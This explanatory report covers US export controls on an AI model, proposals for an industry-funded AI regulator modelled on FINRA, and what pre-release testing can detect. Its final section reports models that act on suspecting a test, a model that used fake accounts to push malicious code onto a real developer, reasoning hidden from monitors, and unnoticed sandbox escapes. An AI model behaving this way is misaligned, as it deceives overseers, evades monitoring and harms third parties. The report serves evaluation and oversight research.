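The settlement gave Anthropic little security. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the promises remained private, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping them.

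### From recall to gate

The controls worked as a recall because they came after Fable 5's public release. Government testers had helped attack the model's safeguards before the launch, but nobody used their work to hold it back. If the decision had come before release, customers would not have built the model into their products only to lose it three days later.

BIS could send a similar letter earlier, because it needs to know only that a model exists and that someone plans to give foreigners access to it. The deemed-export rule could apply before release, because most large American laboratories employ foreign researchers. A letter about an unreleased model could stop those researchers from using it, but not their American colleagues.

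Officials would have to learn about the model in time, and Anthropic has promised them early access to its most capable models. Testing under that promise is still voluntary, but the department can now require a licence after a bad result. Together, the testing and the licence requirement could control the release of closed models, if courts upheld the letters.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's June 12 letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model could well be such a technology. But the same section requires interagency consultation and public notice. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had met those requirements before it singled out the models. Their letter, *Recent Application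 of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same abilities.

The letter's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The section would have been a reasonable basis for barring Chinese and Russian users, but Lutnick used it to bar all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. He did not say what military intelligence use the models would serve. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the section this broadly.

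### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds also require an export, but Fable 5's weights stayed with Anthropic when a foreigner used the model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

| What the government might control | How well the regulations fit | Who would need permission |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well, since they are the actual technology | Foreign staff who handle the weights, but not ordinary users |
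| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item | Foreigners who receive such answers |
| Any use of the model | Poorly, since the user never receives the model | Every foreign user |

In his letter, Lutnick chose the broadest of these. BIS had taken a narrower view for years. It said in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Mayer Brown lists another opinion on remote access from 2011 and reports that all three were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

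The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the position companies had relied on. A company could let foreigners use software running on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. People use Fable 5 in roughly this way.

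Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the same difficulty in the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code that produced it.

The government could reply that a model's answers reveal the technology if someone collects enough of them for distillation, which means training another model on them. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of distilling its models. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed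 exports. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a release.

Rozenshtein's argument about answers avoids this problem, because a user does receive an answer. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner the information needed to build controlled hacking software, that answer might count as technology. The argument's weakness is that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The letter also barred harmless answers along with dangerous ones. The department could justify that only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the two, so the legal dispute depends partly on the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

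Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked power over remote access. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick acted as though he already had this authority. Lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the House vote alone is weak evidence. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence because BIS wrote them.

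Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter became public. Later analyses, written with access to the letter's text, express more doubt about that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

### The November rule on chips

BIS has since issued a general rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), in force since November 19, is meant to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from renting American computing power in third countries. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply such companies with computing power above a set threshold. A data centre that starts serving them later may also need a licence.

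BIS required a licence to export or transfer the chips, but did not declare that logging in to a computer is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exception for remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule therefore does little to support the June letter's much broader claim about models.

BIS also used the November rule to repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. By early December, BIS had issued no general replacement for models. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could describe the technical features that worried it and add models with those features to a temporary category on the control list. Developers could then check a new model against a published standard before launch. At present, they may not learn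 that a model needs a licence until a letter arrives.

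## An industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

After the export controls in June, technology executives complained that the government was making up its rules as it went along. Some wanted a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that would publish binding rules in advance. Congress has used SROs for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, but AI executives usually cite FINRA.

### How FINRA works

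A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities in the United States, and more than 3,000 firms belong. FINRA (2026) describes itself as a not-for-profit organisation that writes rules, examines firms, enforces both its own rules and federal securities law, and registers individual brokers. Industry fees fund it. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. Mark Thomas was a Harvard law student when he published the article in April, three months before Hassabis popularised the idea of a similar regulator for AI.

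To make a major rule change, FINRA sends a draft to the SEC, which invites public comments and decides whether to approve it. This often takes a few months. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also delete a FINRA rule or add one of its own.

FINRA's staff monitor firms, examine them and investigate suspected violations. If they find that a firm has cheated its customers, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay them, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A permanent bar ends the firm's business as a broker, because it has no other regulator to join. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and limits how it spends them, but critics still see a conflict of interest in letting it spend them at all.

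FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). One is the chief executive, ten come from the industry, and the rest represent the public. Small, mid-size and large firms each have reserved seats, so the large firms cannot take all ten industry seats.

### The case for copying it

Thomas argues that a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and may lose customers to a less careful rival, then lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. When Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, it said it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies can't easily agree to slow down together, because coordinating may break antitrust law. If Congress made membership of the regulator compulsory and exempted safety rules from antitrust law, every laboratory would have to do the same tests.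 Voluntary testing can't ensure this, as Anthropic found when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks.

The second advantage is speed. An AI body could update a benchmark almost at once if it had something like FINRA's fast track for minor changes, whereas Congress might take years to amend a law.

An SRO could also pay market salaries. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) puts the benchmark for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than a civil servant can earn. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay that much, collect fees from the industry and skip the usual rule-making delays, but argues that Congress has repeatedly given these freedoms to SROs and never to a direct regulator.

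A private regulator's independence from the White House matters more since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, which allows the president to remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The president cannot remove the directors of a private non-profit, so a laboratory that had quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic had, might get a fairer hearing from them. The protection would be incomplete, because the supervising agency would still answer to the president and could refuse to approve the regulator's rules.

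The idea also had unusually wide support. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. Thomas had predicted such a coalition, since companies would get uniform rules they had helped write, and safety advocates would get enforceable ones. But people who agreed on the outline still disagreed about whether the tests should be compulsory.

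### What Google, Hassabis and Bessent proposed

Google published its version first, in June. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would include both independent members and company representatives. The FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

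Google's paper is less clear about whether companies would have to take part. It cites FINRA as a precedent, but also the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), writes that the organisation would verify "independent, voluntary audits". If companies can decline the audit, FARO would do little about the competitive pressure that Thomas describes.

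Hassabis's July essay is more specific. His standards body would set benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The laboratory would voluntarily share that model for up to 30 days before release, the same maximum the June executive order sets. Testers would look for skill in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. In this first phase, a laboratory could still release a model that did badly in these tests.

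In the second phase, a model would have to pass the body's tests before it could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis says this requirement "could quickly follow" once the testing has proved effective and robust. The testers would at first consult the laboratories about the tests, but would eventually write their own and keep them secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them. They might replace outdated tests every three months. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

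Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped the body would be running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency to have the power to block models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the regulator would report to the SEC. The regulator would let Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks help set safety standards alongside the AI companies. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not yet decided which tests the body would use, who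 would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

| Plan | Supervisor | Who pays | Must a model pass before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | A federal agency | The industry | Unclear; Google's summary calls the audits voluntary |
| Hassabis's standards body | The federal government | Mostly the industry | Not at first; later, for the US market |
| Bessent's plan, as reported | The SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
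| Thomas's SRO | A new agency built from part of CAISI | Companies that supply computing power | Yes, even for internal use |

### Mark Thomas's design

Thomas published the most complete plan on July 30. Membership would be compulsory for anyone with a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is close to the lowest one in the FRONTIER Act, but Thomas would not set lighter duties for developers with little revenue, because he wants start-ups to have a vote on the rules. He accepts that computing power is a rough measure of danger, so the supervising agency would adjust the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The agency could also designate a company as a member if it had clearly arranged its affairs to avoid joining. Thomas gives this power to the agency rather than the SRO because the SRO's existing members could use it to exclude or burden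 competitors.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules for the American market but could not vote or hold board seats. Thomas justifies this partly on political grounds and partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed to take part in sensitive tests. The supervising agency would write separate rules for downloadable models.

The supervising agency would approve or return the SRO's rules, approve its budget, hear appeals and punish the SRO if it neglected its duties. Thomas considers the SEC unsuitable because, although it knows how to oversee SROs, it lacks the expertise and clearances to judge a cyber or biological test. In April he favoured a new agency separate from CAISI. By July he wanted to split CAISI, making its model testers the core of a new regulator within the Commerce Department and leaving its standards work to NIST.

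CAISI has the right expertise, but it was an unstable base for a regulator at the time. Its director, Chris Fall, had just resigned after about three months, and Kahn reports that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in the administration's internal power struggles. It would need more money and political support before it could overrule the largest technology companies.

The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Independent governors could not have a material business relationship with any member company. Members would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing one, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor.

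A new independent governor would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants governors whom the companies respect, but this rule would also let the companies reject a good candidate for being too strict. If there were ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate by withholding their votes. The first independent governors would need a different procedure, since there would be no sitting independent governors to approve them. Congress could name them in the law or create a selection committee.

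Technical staff at the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would draft the rules, with help from experts on loan from the laboratories. Thomas fears that companies would write one adequate set of rules and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular danger by a fixed deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. This combines the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's power to order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard with the SEC's power to change an SRO's rules directly.

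The supervisor would have to approve every new rule, which could slow the SRO down. Thomas's April version let changes to benchmarks take effect immediately, with government review afterwards. The two versions could be combined if the supervisor approved a general testing rule once and let the staff update the questions under it. Congress would need to say how large a change the staff could make without new approval.

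Models would have to pass safety tests before any deployment, even one limited to the developer's own staff. This goes further than Hassabis's plan and would cover the weeks of internal use that usually come before a public launch. Enforcement staff, working separately from those who designed the tests, would also audit how a company chose its data, trained the model and monitored it after release.

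In Thomas's April example, a developer whose model scored above the limit on a test of biological knowledge would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to reduce the danger or withhold the model. A developer that released the model anyway could be fined and have the model suspended. Under the July design, the SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. A company could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

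Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized. This is plausible when a rule burdens some companies more than others, but less so when it burdens them all about equally, since they would then share an interest in leaving it unenforced. In those cases, Thomas relies on the supervisor, which could enforce the rules itself or punish the SRO for failing to.

In April, Thomas wanted the laboratories to pay fees. He later proposed a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No single laboratory could then threaten the SRO's income, and foreign models running on American servers would contribute too. The funders would not be fully separate from the regulated laboratories, because Google both develops frontier models and sells computing power. Congress would set a minimum and maximum charge as a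 share of spending on computing power. The minimum would prevent the industry from underfunding the SRO, and the maximum would limit the SRO's growth.

Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who could take a concern directly to the SRO's board through a joint committee. Officers might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on an evaluation. The licence would give them a professional reason to keep refusing to approve a dangerous model, and a qualification that other employers recognised.

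Thomas thinks only Congress could create the full system, but the president could start a voluntary version using the Defense Production Act. Ball and Frazier had found nothing in that law that could compel testing. Thomas would use it more modestly, to protect companies from antitrust claims while they agreed on standards. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to models that met those standards.

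### Examining brokers and testing models

FINRA's examiners mostly judge conduct. They can check whether a firm kept the required records or supervised its employees, because rules already define what the firm should have done. An AI regulator could do some of the same work, such as establishing whether a laboratory had run the required tests or whether executives had overruled a safety officer.

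Judging the model itself is harder. Nguyen and colleagues write that frontier assessment has no settled science. Models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, test results often come without a measure of uncertainty, and a certificate may be out of date once the system changes. Testers may also miss a dangerous skill because they tried the wrong prompts, whereas a broker who breaks a rule usually leaves evidence. FINRA is therefore a better precedent for auditing laboratories than for deciding that a model is safe to release. Hassabis partly allows for this, because he would require a pass only after the tests have been shown to work. Thomas allows for it less, because his SRO would require a pass from the start.

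Frontier evaluations could also endanger national security, which FINRA's findings usually don't. An evaluation could produce a working method of attack, and a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, and colleagues warn that too much secrecy could turn the regulator into an extension of the intelligence agencies, while too little access to sensitive work would leave some dangers unexamined. Secrecy would also conflict with public comment, a feature of FINRA that Thomas wants to keep, because the public can't usefully comment on a classified safety threshold.

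High salaries do not fully solve the expertise problem either, because most people who can test frontier models already work for the companies that make them. An evaluator might leave a laboratory to test its models and expect to return. A body with few qualified staff would also depend on the laboratories for access to models, which they currently grant one release at a time. Compulsory membership could secure this access but would not increase the number of experts.

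Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work by who funds it. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would protect the standards better than a board majority alone could. However, the standard-setters would need money from Congress or another outside source, and supporters of an SRO had hoped to avoid depending on annual appropriations.

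### FINRA's record and capture by members

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them now and then than to follow the rules.

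FINRA's treatment of high-risk brokers illustrates this criticism. FINRA gained the power to label such firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but gave the label to none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to previously expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises lawyers who work on securities disputes, and FINRA may have had information that justified not labelling some of the 13. But if SLCG was right about even a few of them, FINRA was slow to use a power designed for the worst firms.

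Thomas replies that a new body could learn from the mistakes in FINRA's long history. A 1994 scandal over prices on the Nasdaq stock market led the SEC to require more public representatives on the board of FINRA's predecessor. After Bernie Madoff's investment fraud, FINRA opened an office for whistleblowers. An AI body would also have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000, so a careless laboratory would be easier to notice.

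With so few members, though, each would have more power. FINRA can expel a small broker without most investors noticing, but an AI regulator that barred one of five leading laboratories would cut off millions of users. Fines might not deter such companies either. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A multimillion-dollar fine would matter much less to it than a month's delay to a new model.

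FINRA is trying to weaken its public-majority rules, one of the protections that AI proposals copy. On November 2, it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. They would keep their majority on the audit committee, but industry governors could hold a majority on the nominating and regulatory policy committees.

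The public majority stems from a 1996 SEC order, issued after the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to oversee Nasdaq properly and let the market's dealers influence its enforcement. FINRA argues that circumstances have changed because the association sold Nasdaq in 2006 and professional staff now control enforcement decisions. It also says that more industry governors would bring expertise and represent a wider range of firms.

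These reasons may be good ones for brokers, but they would not apply to AI, because the companies on the board would still have a conflict of interest as sellers of the models being tested. Thomas cited FINRA's majority of 12 public governors to 10 from industry as his example in July, and FINRA asked to reverse it about three months later. Congress could make such a change harder by writing the independent majority into the law that created an AI regulator, instead of leaving it to the regulator's bylaws.

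Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts an SRO as one part of AI regulation but not as a replacement for public oversight. Thomas would probably agree that it should be only one part, since he would confine the SRO to catastrophic risks and leave job losses and copyright to others. But an SRO that ignored the harms most people notice could struggle to win their trust, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Foreign governments also might not accept standards from an American body funded by American companies.

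### Bengio's demand for a fixed path

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads research at the safety organisation LawZero, objected to the voluntary first phase of Hassabis's plan. According to Kahn, Bengio accepted the pragmatic argument but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis has a reasonable case for starting with voluntary testing and not fixing a date to make it compulsory. A poor compulsory test could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and companies would learn to pass it without becoming safer. A voluntary period would give the evaluators a chance to find the test's faults, while a fixed date might force them to use it before it was ready.

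But Hassabis does not say who would judge the tests "effective and robust", or by when. Laboratories that disliked mandatory review could keep finding faults in the tests, which will always have some because models keep changing. Bengio's roadmap would not need to specify every detail of the tests. Congress could set a date for compulsory participation and require the supervisor to explain publicly any decision to postpone the pass requirement. Companies would then have a reason to help improve the tests during the voluntary phase, since they would eventually have to take them.

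### Cato's doubts

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the appeal of letting technical experts write tests under government supervision, but doubts that it would stay simple. When Congress gave stock exchanges power to regulate themselves in 1934, the SEC was meant to intervene rarely, keeping "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as its chairman William O. Douglas put it. Self-regulation failed often enough that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. Cato expects an AI body to follow the same path, adding procedures for approvals and appeals until it works like the slow agency it was supposed to replace.

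The SEC has supervised FINRA closely for decades, yet FINRA can still make minor rule changes at once and often gets a new rule approved within months. That would be quick for a federal agency, but it might still be slow for AI laboratories that release a new model every few months, particularly if every disputed test result led to an appeal.

Cato would divide the work among several "mini-FINRAs". One for cyber risks might answer to CISA, and another for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, while a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to block a model. CAISI would define which models counted as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

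Specialists might notice dangers that a general regulator missed, and a model built only for biology could skip irrelevant cyber tests. But the models causing the most concern are general-purpose and would need approval from several bodies. No existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its users or escapes its developer's control. Cato also acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. Cato's division of powers is more convincing than its division of subjects, because keeping a product off the market needs more public accountability than choosing test questions.

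### Whether the Constitution allows it

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts allow Congress to give a private organisation a role in regulating an industry only if the organisation remains subordinate to government officials. Thomas would therefore have the supervisor approve all the SRO's rules and hear appeals.

A case against FINRA suggests that an appeal may sometimes come too late if a private regulator's decision has already taken effect. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and concerned expulsion, but a laboratory could argue that a private body's refusal to pass its main product harms it in a similar way. Under Thomas's proposal, only the supervisor could suspend a released model, but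 the SRO could keep an unreleased model off the market by failing it. Congress would reduce the legal risk by requiring the supervisor to confirm a failing result within days.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a different objection for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how government officers must be appointed, and it requires the president to appoint the most important ones with the Senate's consent. Morgan argues that FINRA's staff exercise executive power because they enforce federal law, but were not appointed as the clause requires. The foundation made this argument in a court brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Morgan concludes that there can be no FINRA for AI because FINRA is unconstitutional.

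That conclusion goes well beyond the Alpine ruling, and FINRA is still operating. Supporters could say that FINRA's staff are private employees and that the SEC, whose commissioners are properly appointed, has final authority. But more supervision would not fully answer Morgan, who objects both to how much power these people have and to how they got their jobs.

The objection also threatens one of the main reasons for choosing an SRO. Thomas wants governors whom the president cannot remove, so that the body can resist political pressure. Morgan sees it as part of the problem that people who enforce federal law would be beyond the president's control. If Congress let the president appoint and dismiss the governors, the body would be easier to defend in court but much less independent. Congress could instead keep the governors independent, limit the body to testing, and leave all enforcement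 to the supervisor. That arrangement would probably survive a challenge more easily, but the power to block a model would then rest with an agency under the president, much as it would under direct regulation.

### The draft order stalls

Over the summer, the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies that make the most advanced models. It had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Thomas thinks compulsory membership and binding rules need a statute, so an order could not have created everything in his plan, but it could have started something closer to Hassabis's voluntary first phase.

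The White House instead chose to let AI companies regulate themselves, without creating a regulator. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the six signatories of the September 29 accord agreed to audits, board oversight and regular meetings to set standards. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported. Sacks, who had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July, now said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start".

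Trump signed an executive order on AI that day. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By early December, the White House had announced no order to create an SRO, and Hassabis's hope of having one in operation by the end of the year looked very unlikely to be met. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become laws or regulations. Until then, the companies can agree on a standard at their meetings, but they have no supervisor to approve it and no way to make a competitor follow it.

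## What a review before release can and cannot detect

Whoever controls a release, be it a laboratory choosing its partners, an official drafting an export-control letter or a licensed assessor, has only a few weeks to judge whether the model is dangerous. Testers can answer some questions firmly, but on others they can report only that they looked and found nothing.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

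A successful attack is good evidence. If a model breaks into a simulated corporate network, it has the skill to do so, and a sceptic can rerun the test. If other people can repeat a prompt that gets past the safeguards, the safeguards have a hole. People can agree that the hole exists even if they disagree about how much it matters, as Anthropic and the White House did in June.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the tester may have written a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. Another difficulty is finding the most that a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, tried to do this quickly before Mythos 5's release by giving the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could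 not find the model's upper limit.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

Harder tests would help, but testers would have to keep writing new ones as models improve. Mythos Preview had already completed both of UK AISI's simulated multistep attacks, so those two tests could not measure how much better its successors were. Testers have no agreed scale for some dangers. OpenAI's June plan would have companies evaluate how much AI is speeding up AI research, but it leaves CAISI to work out how to measure that.

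### The arithmetic of a clean result

A test that finds no harmful behavior can still miss behavior that is rare. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to get a hypothetical model to do something harmful, and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of all 1,000 failing would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests from customers would produce about 3,000 harmful responses.

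The tester can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts made without a failure. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million such attempts. The next table reverses the calculation, starting from the true rate.

| True failure rate (illustration) | Chance that 1,000 tests reveal it | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 10,000 |
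| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 |

A short review will almost certainly catch a fault that appears once in a hundred attempts, but it will usually miss one that appears once in ten thousand, even though users of a popular model would encounter it repeatedly.

Fable 5's testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A similar calculation is possible here if searches succeed at a steady average rate, although hours are not independent attempts because testers learn from each failure. If testers found nothing in 3,000 hours, again as an illustration, the rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. After launch, 1,000 people trying at the same time would put in 1,000 hours of searching every hour.

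This comparison understates how much a review can find, because professional testers are better at the work than most people who would try it after launch. But it also understates the harm from what they miss. A random fault harms one user at a time, while a universal jailbreak, once someone finds and publishes it, works for everybody until the company fixes it. Anthropic was therefore probably right to expect that someone would find one eventually.

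Test results are more useful if they include how much work it took to break the safeguards. In December 2025, the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. An official can weigh that figure against the harm an attacker might do in the time left over, which isn't possible if testers report only "none found".

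### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers, which has become doubtful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that when AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

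A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour in 96% of cases. In its own audits, Anthropic tried to measure the more worrying cases, where the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

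A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will look safer than it is. But a model might also behave worse in a test because it believes nobody real can get hurt. UK AISI came across something like this in July, weeks after Anthropic had first given Mythos 5 to its partners.

The institute had given the model a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers deliberately gave it internet access, as an attacker would have, and ran it without the cyber safeguards that protect Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious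 Code*, 2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in a simulation for UK AISI to test whether the model acted as it did because it thought the developer was part of the game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

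That advice is sound for bad results but does not help with good ones. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. A release decision could depend on which explanation is right, and test scores alone cannot establish that.

Testers can look for the answer in the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but this method is getting weaker too. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. A model that can reason this much without writing could also decide how to behave in a test and not reveal it in its written reasoning, although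 the experiment does not show that any model has done so. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

In another of UK AISI's experiments, researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs, so the share of all runs that ended in an unnoticed escape was much lower than 45%. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网 reports that the institute considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that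 the decline in detection will reverse by itself.

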